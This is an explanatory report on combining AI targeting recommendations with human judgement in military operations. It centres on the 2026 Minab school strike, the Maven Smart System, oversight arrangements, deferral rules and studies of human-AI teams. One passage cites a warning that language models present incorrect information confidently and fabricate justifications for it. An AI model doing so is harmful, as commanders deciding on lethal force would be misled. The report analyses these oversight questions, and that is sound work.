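# Combining AI recommendations with human judgement in military operations

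## What AI recommends in military operations and what people add

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, identify objects, rank possible targets and suggest plans, while a person keeps the formal decision to act. Such software is usually called an AI decision-support system, and a person may accept or reject its output. The operator, who receives that output and acts on it or approves action, may be an intelligence analyst, a member of a weapons crew or a commander, depending on the task. Most of the public argument is about targeting, the process of choosing what to attack and with what, because mistakes there kill people.

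### Is the building still a military site?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so what is known about the sequence of events comes largely from satellite images and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

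The question was whether a building on a US target list, once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, still belonged to that base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, at some point between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. Satellite images showed the changes, but someone had to notice them and enter them in the target database. An analyst noticed them in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites Los Angeles Times reporting. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. That database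 continued to list the building as a military facility.

At the next step, US Central Command, which conducted the strike, used AI through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The information Maven displayed about the school has not been made public. Accounts of the AI's role conflict. The Decoder wrote that Claude, a large language model (a program that generates text in answer to written requests) embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The school could have been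 hit without a malfunction, because software that compares a target list with a database will find no discrepancy if both contain the same outdated entry.

The next step was approval, which under US doctrine is a commander's decision. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. Reports also differ on what information the approvers had. Officials told Bloomberg, as summarised by The Free Press Journal, that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. CNN's sources, as relayed in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, said that the targeting systems did carry warnings about outdated Iranian records and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Both accounts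 could be true of different people. In either case, the analyst's directly relevant observation did not reach the commanders.

### What decision-support systems do

Current military systems can help identify friendly and enemy forces, detect patterns, route units, allocate supplies and generate courses of action (alternative plans for a mission), according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In detection, the most basic of these tasks, a model trained on labelled images marks the vehicles or launchers in a new image. Data fusion combines sources, so that a radar track, a phone signal and a drone picture of the same truck appear as one object on a map. Ukraine's Delta system consolidates battlefield sensor data in roughly this way. Ranking orders objects by a score, such as military importance. In Gaza, Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to generate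 targeting recommendations. Language models let a staff officer type a question about a site and receive a summary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in a report that these models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

The tasks given to AI differ in how easily a person can check the result. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), which covers decisions to start a war rather than targeting, sorts AI contributions by whose work the software takes on: junior staff spot enemy vehicles in images, trained analysts find patterns in movements or communications, and senior analysts set out probable scenarios with recommended actions. An operator who doubts that the software has found a vehicle can look at the image, but has no comparable way to check a forecast of enemy intentions. The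 operator may never find out whether the forecast was right, because acting on it changes what happens next.

A decision-support system processes data to help people decide, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, draws this distinction in its *Frequently asked questions*. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same type of software might either control a weapon directly or advise on targeting. The difference therefore lies in how the software is connected to the weapon, and an armed force could change that connection without changing the algorithm. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*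 (2025) would rule out feeding recommendations directly into weapons that target human beings autonomously.

Two common phrases describe the person's role. A human is *in the loop* when the process halts until a person takes a positive step, such as approving a target. A human is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the strike goes ahead only when the human is on the loop. The ICRC describes something close to the on-the-loop arrangement when it asks that users of autonomous weapons be able to supervise them effectively, intervene in time and deactivate them. Decision support, as defined above, keeps a human in the loop, but this only means that a person must act before the process continues. Someone who launches an attack solely because of the software's output, whom the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp", is also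 in the loop.

### Where AI enters the targeting process

US doctrine divides targeting into six stages, which Just Security describes. The AI tasks in the table come mostly from the ICRC's submission and from Kahn and colleagues. The entry for combat assessment is an inference from what image-detection software can do.

| Stage | What people do | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's objectives, guidance and intent | The commander states what the operation should achieve and within which limits | Predictions of enemy action, suggested strategies |
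| Target development and prioritisation | Staff establish what an object is, whether it is a lawful target and how much it matters | Object detection, data fusion, pattern finding, ranked lists |
| Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate the effects | Weapon options, estimates of civilian casualties |
| Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns units | Faster delivery of information, summaries |
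| Mission planning and force execution | Units plan the attack, check the target and strike | Routes, alerts that civilians are present |
| Combat assessment | Staff judge what the attack did | Comparison of images from before and after |

Target development matters most, because every later stage takes its result as given. Just Security places the likely failure at Minab at this stage. If the record wrongly describes a building as military and unoccupied, the estimate of civilian harm will be low even if the arithmetic is faultless, and the attack will look proportionate to a commander who reads the estimate. The ICRC describes the same danger where several decision-support systems build on one another, because an error in one can cascade through the whole process.

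Before anyone uses force, there must also be *positive identification*, the degree of certainty about a target's identity or hostile intent that the rules of engagement require. Rules of engagement are the orders that tell a force when and how it may use its weapons. A detection model's confidence score is not positive identification, because a score of 0.95 for "truck" concerns only the kind of object in the picture, not who owns the truck or what it is carrying. Positive identification must also hold at the moment of the attack. According to Just Security, the law of armed conflict similarly requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian and, in case of doubt, to presume that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not in military use.

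### Contextual judgement

People can add contextual judgement to the software's output. This means deciding what a situation is and what it calls for, using local, recent or unrecorded facts, the purpose of the mission and the rules in force. Contextual judgement has several parts, which fail in different ways. The examples that follow are invented.

Some facts are missing from the data. For example, a village elder might tell a patrol that displaced families now live in the old police post. No sensor picks this up, and unless a soldier records the conversation in the right system, only the people who were there will know what the elder said.

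People can also add facts that are newer than the data. For example, a drone image from the morning might show armoured vehicles in a warehouse yard, but by noon an observer has watched them leave and an aid convoy pull in. The model can also be out of date. The ICRC points out that training data can lose their value quickly once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Even a new image may then go through a model trained on how the enemy used to operate.

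The meaning of behaviour depends on its setting. Men digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb, or they may be farmers clearing an irrigation channel while it is cool. Someone who knows the valley and the season can use that knowledge, which isn't in the video, to help tell these apart. Software can calculate where a shell will land far better than it can determine what a group of people intends. CSET similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack both accurate models and directly observed data.

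People also add knowledge of the commander's purpose. For example, a system ranks a bridge first on its target list because enemy supplies cross it, but the commander wants the bridge intact because her own brigade has to use it on Thursday. Nothing in the ranking is false, but it doesn't take her plan into account.

Finally, people judge whether an attack is legally and morally justified. If a rocket launcher stands next to an occupied block of flats, software might estimate that an attack would kill six civilians. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the estimate alone is not enough to decide that. The ICRC notes that some states already use computers to make such estimates, which commanders treat as one source of information among others. The ICRC interprets the law as requiring a person to decide whether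 an attack is lawful.

Better engineering could shorten this list. A connected database would have passed the analyst's 2019 note from Minab to the target planners, and newer imagery matches conditions on the ground more closely. It is much harder to see how engineering could take over weighing lives against military advantage. People also misjudge context. The patrol may misunderstand the elder, and local knowledge can turn into prejudice.

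### Following and rejecting advice

An operator can err by trusting the software too much or too little. *Automation bias* means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on incorrect guidance, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system issued no alert. A crew that fires at an aircraft because the display wrongly marks it as hostile commits an error of commission. A staff officer who approves an old target record because no warning appeared commits an error of omission. If the account Bloomberg's sources gave is accurate, this second pattern occurred at Central Command. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting algorithmic advice despite knowing, or being able to see, that it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues stress that a person without automation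 bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Lost benefit; algorithm aversion if the operator could have seen that the advice was the more reliable option |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission, or of omission if the "advice" was a missing alert; automation bias if the operator trusted the system beyond its accuracy | Sound rejection |

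Rejection covers both *override*, which means deciding against a recommendation after considering it, and *disregard*, which means giving it no weight, whether or not the operator considered it. *Calibrated reliance* means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. It can only be established over many decisions, because someone who follows a highly accurate system will sometimes make a mistake by following it, even without any bias.

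A human veto improves accuracy only when more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator who follows all of them is right 90 times, while one who rejects ten at random rejects, on average, nine good recommendations and one bad one, and is right only 82 times. If local knowledge allows the operator to reject six bad recommendations while mistakenly rejecting three good ones, the operator is right 93 times.

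That rule treats both mistakes as equally bad, which in targeting they rarely are. Suppose a wrongful strike is *c* times as bad as a missed valid target, and *p* is the probability that a recommendation to strike is wrong. Rejecting the recommendation is better whenever *p* × *c* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *c*). If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, rejecting is better whenever the chance of error is above one in ten, so an operator can sensibly refuse advice that is probably correct. No armed force's rules reduce to this formula, and an operator can often wait and look again, which may be better than either accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

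People disagree about how much protection the human decision gives in practice. Defenders of the present arrangement hold that it is enough for a trained person to have the final say. Critics argue that this approval becomes a formality, because people who must make many decisions quickly come to accept whatever the system recommends. Others argue that operators who disregard the system often have good reason to, since they may know something about the situation that is not in its data.

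## Ways to combine a human and a machine judgement

How much protection the human decision gives depends partly on how an armed force divides the work between people and an AI system. A *hybrid arrangement* fixes that division, including who judges first and who may overrule whom. The same analyst and software can produce different results under different arrangements, because the order of the steps determines what the analyst knows when forming a view. An invented case makes the arrangements easier to compare. A drone camera picks up a truck driving towards a checkpoint, and someone has to decide whether it is hostile.

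### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. In the version that later writers usually reproduce, the computer offers a set of options at level 2, narrows the set at level 3 and suggests a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves (a human in the loop), and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time (a human on the loop). From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports afterwards.

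A single number for the level of automation can't describe software that does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each its own level. It recommends that designers choose levels first by their effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of errors. In this scheme, a typical targeting platform is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, while a commander still chooses the action.

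Many researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people alert. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several levels in a dynamic control task, and describes intermediate levels as a proposed way to keep operators involved and reduce the problems that arise when they are out of the loop. It is doubtful how well such models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels also do not cover some choices a military designer has to make, such as whether the operator sees the truck before or after the software's label for it.

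### The AI recommends and a person approves

In the most familiar arrangement, software processes drone footage, labels a truck hostile and sends the label to an operator, perhaps with the supporting images. The operator approves or rejects the label. The operator considers the context last, after first seeing the truck already labelled hostile.

This arrangement can fail even if the operator examines every recommendation carefully. The operator can reject a false alarm but can't catch a threat that the software missed, because a truck that the software doesn't flag never appears in the operator's queue. The operator may also approve recommendations without really checking them.

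AI can do much of the work before a human is asked to approve the result. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines a system for the Brazilian armed forces built from AI agents, programs that plan several steps and use other software to carry them out. A coordinating agent breaks an officer's request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to limited data. The officer receives a recommendation and the chain of evidence behind it. A human must approve anything that would affect operational or weapon systems, and the design excludes autonomous offensive action. The agents may compile administrative reports fairly freely, but at the tactical level they may only issue alerts and suggestions.

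The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it in an exercise. Braga and colleagues would measure, among other things, how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations. Neither figure means much without a record of whether the person or the system was right. An override rate of 2%, for example, could mean that the software is excellent or that the approver has stopped checking its recommendations.

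### The person judges first

The order can be reversed, so that the operator watches the footage and records a judgement, perhaps with a confidence rating, before seeing the software's answer and deciding whether to revise. The first judgement is free of the AI's influence, and a later reviewer can see whether the operator changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The main drawback of having operators record a judgement before they see the AI's answer is the labour involved. Someone has to look at every case, so the method suits a short list of serious decisions much better than a search through thousands of hours of video. Some operators will also defend a view they have already committed to, while others will enter a token guess because the AI's answer is coming anyway. If the software chose which cases to send for review, an operator who knows this has already learned part of the AI's answer,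 so their judgement is not fully independent.

### Separate judgements and a third party

Alternatively, the operator and the software can each judge the truck without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, both answers go to a third party, such as a senior analyst.

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, with only two possible answers and unrelated errors. In 100 cases, both are right 72 times and both are wrong twice. The senior analyst receives the other 26, of which the software has 18 right and the operator eight. An analyst who always sided with the software would settle 18 of the 26 correctly, or 69%, making the whole arrangement exactly as accurate as the software alone. The senior analyst therefore has to be right in more than 69% of these cases to justify the extra people.

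In practice, the software's errors and the operator's are usually related. If both rely on the same outdated record, they will make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the operator shares all of the software's errors, so ten wrong answers in 100 pass without review and only ten disagreements reach the senior analyst. Someone who counted only the disagreements would wrongly conclude that the arrangement had improved.

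### The AI acts unless someone stops it

When there is no time to ask for approval, as with incoming rockets, a commander can set limits in advance and let the system act within them. The limits might specify what kinds of object it may engage, where and when. The operator is then on the loop, which means the system notifies them that it is about to act and they have a short time to veto.

A veto works only if the operator recognises the problem and stops the system in time. If an operator looks at half of the notices in time and recognises 60% of the errors among them, the veto prevents 30% of the wrong actions. The nature of the work makes both rates hard to maintain. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

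The limits can also go out of date. A commander who permits a system to engage any vehicle on a closed road is relying on the road staying closed. If a local official reopens it for an evacuation, the system may remain within its limits even though the reason for them no longer applies.

### The AI passes on the cases it is unsure of

Under deferral, the software handles some cases itself and sends others to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Later researchers added a model of what happens after the software declines, because handing over a case helps only if the person is likely to do better than the software.

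Under the basic rule, the software should defer to a person on a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability the software assigns to its own best answer. Suppose it gives the truck a 60% chance of being hostile and a 40% chance of being harmless. It should defer to an analyst who is right about 75% of such cases, but decide itself if the analyst is right about only 55%. The software's uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify deferring. In a method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, "defer" is an extra possible answer beside the ordinary labels. Training always rewards the software for choosing the true label, and also rewards it for choosing "defer" in cases that the human expert got right.

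The rule needs an estimate of the person's accuracy, which varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A system that assumed constant accuracy would keep sending cases to tired readers. Mou and colleagues' method instead uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to defer. It outperformed standard deferral on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in those tests were simulated, with accuracy that followed set curves. A military version would need someone to verify the analyst's recent answers quickly, which is often impossible with targets.

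People also have limited time to review answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose uncertain answers join a queue for human review. The optimal rule is to defer to a person when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from review, including the delay to later cases. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an error causes a loss of 10 units. If review causes a loss of 1 unit, the system should defer any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If a longer queue raises the loss from review to 4 units, that threshold falls to 60%. So during a heavy attack, even an optimally designed system will accept answers without review that it would have sent to a person on a quiet day.

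Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system gets feedback on its answers only in the cases it defers to human review. If a few early results make it overconfident about one type of case, it stops deferring that type and never receives the evidence that would correct it. To guard against this, their algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy until enough reviews have come in. Their analysis assumes that the human experts are always right.

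Deferral is also weak when the missing fact lies outside the software's data. A database entry that is clear and consistent but ten years old does not lower the software's confidence, so the school in Minab might well have looked like an easy case.

### Autonomy that rises and falls

Designers can let the AI's authority change during the operation. The software might take over tasks when the operator's workload rises and hand them back when confidence in its output is low. These signals can conflict, because an attack usually increases both workload and uncertainty. Handing tasks back is also risky, since the operator may receive the hardest part of the task after being least involved in the earlier part.

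Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of such a team. "Co-learning" means that the person and the AI each adapt to feedback from the other. The model follows six quantities over time: the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the operator's trust, the AI's authority and the operator's mental workload. An equation gives the rate at which each one rises or falls. The equation for authority is

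rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

with weights that the researchers chose for their example. In that hypothetical example, a force plans a cyberattack that will shut down air-defence servers in a coastal city for 60 minutes, at some risk to hospital communications and shipping. An operator and an AI system have an hour to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The simulation starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25, AI authority at 0.20 and uncertainty at 0.35.

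For the first 30 minutes, expertise and competence rise, and the AI is cautiously given more authority. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the AI's authority, and the AI loses that authority abruptly. The model's proportionality score, which compares military advantage with civilian harm, is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the team would have to delay, replan or abort.

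The authority equation suggests why the withdrawal comes so late. At the starting values, the awareness and uncertainty terms are both 0.0875 and cancel out, leaving only trust, which raises authority. If awareness and uncertainty stayed at those values, the equation would not reduce authority until trust fell below zero. A designer could learn from this that a brake of this strength acts too late.

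The simulation can't show how soldiers would behave, because it used no human participants or field data and its starting values were assumptions. Maathuis and Cools cite the fall in authority under uncertainty as support for the model because it is consistent with doctrine, but they wrote the equations to produce that fall. Military advantage also falls when the AI loses authority, partly because the model makes advantage depend on authority. The printed equation for workload appears to have a sign error, since it makes workload fall faster when the operator does more by hand. Another rule slows the flow of tasks when the operator has too much to do, which a planning cell may be able to arrange but a crew under missile attack can't.

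### Combining an AI flag with a ground observation

Most of these arrangements require someone to combine an AI output with another piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the right way to do this. The person starts with the odds that the truck is hostile before seeing any evidence, then multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the truck were hostile than if it were harmless.

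Suppose one truck in five on this road is hostile, so the prior odds that a truck is hostile are 1 to 4. The AI flags 90% of hostile trucks and 10% of harmless ones, so a hostile truck is nine times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. A patrol then reports that the truck is carrying a family and their furniture, which the patrol is ten times as likely to see if the truck is harmless than if it is hostile.

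| Evidence so far | Multiply odds by | Odds, hostile to harmless | Probability hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| AI flag | 9 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| AI flag and patrol report | 1/10 | 9 to 40 | 18% |

The 69% often surprises people who have heard that the system catches 90% of hostile trucks. Out of 100 trucks, 20 are hostile and the AI flags 18 of them. It also flags 8 of the 80 harmless ones, so 18 of the 26 flagged trucks, or 69%, are hostile.

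The last line of the table assumes the flag and the report are independent once it is known whether the truck is hostile. Suppose the patrol's report had already gone into the AI system, and the 90% and 10% rates describe its performance with such reports included. The 69% then already reflects the family and the furniture, and an operator who lowers it to 18% counts that evidence twice. If the system's output captures everything relevant in its inputs, as an ideal probability estimate would, the figure should stay at 69%. A bare flag leaves out detail, so the report might still justify some adjustment, but the operator couldn't work out how much from the two rates.

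Double counting can also make a target look more certain than it is. If an analyst "confirms" the flag by looking at the same blurred image, and the staff treat this as a second independent flag of equal strength, the odds rise to 81 to 4 and the probability to 95%. If the analyst's answer only repeats what the image already showed, the probability is still 69%. The operator therefore needs the *provenance* of each item, which is the record of where it came from, when it was collected and what people or software did to it afterwards.

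### From a probability to a decision

Knowing that the probability is 18% or 69% doesn't settle what to do. The rule for refusing a recommendation to strike can be restated in terms of the probability that the truck is hostile. If *p* is that probability, *W* the cost of a wrongful strike and *M* the cost of missing a real threat, striking has the lower expected cost only when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

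If a wrongful strike and a missed threat are equally bad, the threshold for striking is 50%, and the patrol's report reverses the decision by lowering the probability from 69% to 18%. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The flag alone then does not justify a strike, so the report lowers the probability without changing the decision. The legal duty to verify and the requirement for positive identification still apply, however bad a missed threat would be.

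A detection model usually produces a score, and a developer or staff officer chooses in advance the threshold at which the operator sees a flag. Suppose they lower it so that the system catches 97% of hostile trucks but also flags 30% of harmless ones. A flagged truck on the same road then has a 45% chance of being hostile, down from 69%, although the symbol on the screen looks the same. An operator who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how likely a flagged truck is to be hostile.

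### When overrides help

The rule that more than half of the rejected recommendations must be wrong can be turned into a test of how well an operator separates wrong advice from right advice. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *s* the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects and *f* the share of right recommendations that he or she rejects. With two possible answers, overrides gain (1 − *a*) × *s* correct decisions and lose *a* × *f*. They improve accuracy only when

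*s* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, then to improve accuracy the operator must catch wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right advice. An operator who catches 60% of the errors but rejects 7% of the good recommendations lowers accuracy slightly, because in 100 cases they correct six errors and introduce 6.3. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is 99.

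An operator who sees only the image the AI used will struggle to reach these ratios. An operator who also has a patrol report that the AI never received will find it far easier, because the report identifies particular recommendations that are likely to be wrong.

If all the recommendations are to strike, and a wrongful strike is again *c* times as bad as a missed threat, the required ratio falls to *a* / ((1 − *a*) × *c*). If accuracy is 90% and *c* is 9, the required ratio is 1, so any operator who is more likely to reject a bad strike than a good one reduces the expected harm. The same operator could appear to fail in an experiment that counted only correct answers.

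### Do people and AI decide better together?

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this synergy and looks for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most were civilian, with participants such as doctors, students and online workers. Each experiment measured how well the people alone, the AI alone and the combination performed, which gave 370 comparisons.

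On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures differences in standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did beat people working alone, by 0.64. A military that compares its analysts with and without AI could therefore see a clear improvement even though the software alone would have been more accurate.

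Results varied widely around the average. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Tasks that required choosing between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19 that could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

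One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people's departures from the AI's answers led to a net loss of four right answers in 100. On the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. The researchers hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the override condition. But the participants saw only the item, the AI's prediction and sometimes a description of the AI's accuracy on that type of item. They had nothing like the patrol's report, so the results are less informative about an operator with outside information.

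In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The average loss therefore mostly reflects systems in which the AI recommends and a person approves. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but this was based on four comparisons and could easily have been chance.

These experiments predate most current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) with almost entirely new studies, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 once the researchers excluded outlying experiments.

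The newer data partly change the earlier account of what helps. Dividing the work into different subtasks was associated with better results on both measures, and explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory because experiments that differ in one feature often differ in others too, and because they did not correct for testing many features at once. The automated method could also introduce errors, and the researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage.

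The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and classifiers, so it applies more to a language model that summarises intelligence than to software that marks vehicles in drone footage. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person improved on the software.

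## The case for AI recommendations with a human final decision

Experiments on human-AI combinations suggest that people, on average, do better with AI than without it. That is the main comparison for an armed force that intends to keep a person in charge of every strike, and defence officials base their case on it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the case to Congress in May 2026. According to his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), before the Pentagon's first large AI programme began in 2017, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. People who work like that get tired and miss things, and they never see most of what the sensors collect. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is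 Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

Software can search all of this material and point analysts to the parts worth examining, which should leave them more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that halved the time spent gathering data would leave about 17 times as much time for analysis, provided analysts used all the time saved for that purpose.

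The commander then supplies the context the software lacks. Training is supposed to keep commanders from trusting the output too much. In the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets showed less automation bias than the general public, which gives this some support.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used against Iran, is the Pentagon's main attempt to put this argument into practice. It grew out of Project Maven, which Cukor directed. According to CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and displayed them on one map.

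Vision models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select the target, and the software ranks the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request goes up the chain of command for approval in the same software, and analysts record the damage there after the strike. Stanley said in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work and had moved detections between them by hand.

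Maven's language models can answer typed questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

This design makes it easier for an analyst who doubts a yellow box to compare it with radar or signals data on the same map. It also removes one source of error, because nobody has to retype coordinates. It does not correct outdated records like the one at Minab.

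### The 18th Airborne Corps comparison

The best-known figure for Maven's performance comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed its version of Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers find, identify, prioritise and strike practice targets, starting with simulations and ending with live fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and handled targets that had to be struck quickly. Many in the field regard that older cell as the most efficient in US military history.

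Probasco reports that one targeting cell matched another's performance with a hundredth of the staff. Kahn and colleagues incorrectly describe this result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. She deliberately left out operational details, so a reader can't tell whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else. She gives no rate of wrong identifications for either cell.

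The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, so the count of 20 probably leaves out people whose work the cell depended on. An exercise against practice targets also cannot show how often a cell would have killed civilians.

Probasco reports that soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, and that when changing weather degraded one algorithm, they worked with the developers to improve it. This supports the officials' case, since a trained person with the final decision is supposed to make such corrections. But noticing that a tool has been performing badly all morning is easier than noticing that one particular recommendation is wrong.

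### Central Command's account of the war against Iran

On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He did not name the tools.

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first week. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper's *Statement for the Record* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,500 strikes after 38 days of major combat. The pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets staff had prepared before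 the war, so the totals alone can't show how much Maven contributed.

Stanley told Congress that AI had compressed targeting "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Presumably the first figure refers to single steps, such as searching data, and the second to coordinating the whole process. If so, staff still had some time to think. Neither figure measures how many recommendations staff rejected or how many targets proved wrong.

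### What the 2026 strategy asks for

The Pentagon wants to extend this way of working to the whole force. A memorandum of 9 January 2026 directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, with wider access to data and more computing power, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memorandum, the U.S. Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), sets up seven "pace-setting projects" for the 2026 fiscal year. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. Another, Ender's Foundry, is a simulation environment for working out how people and machines should fight together.

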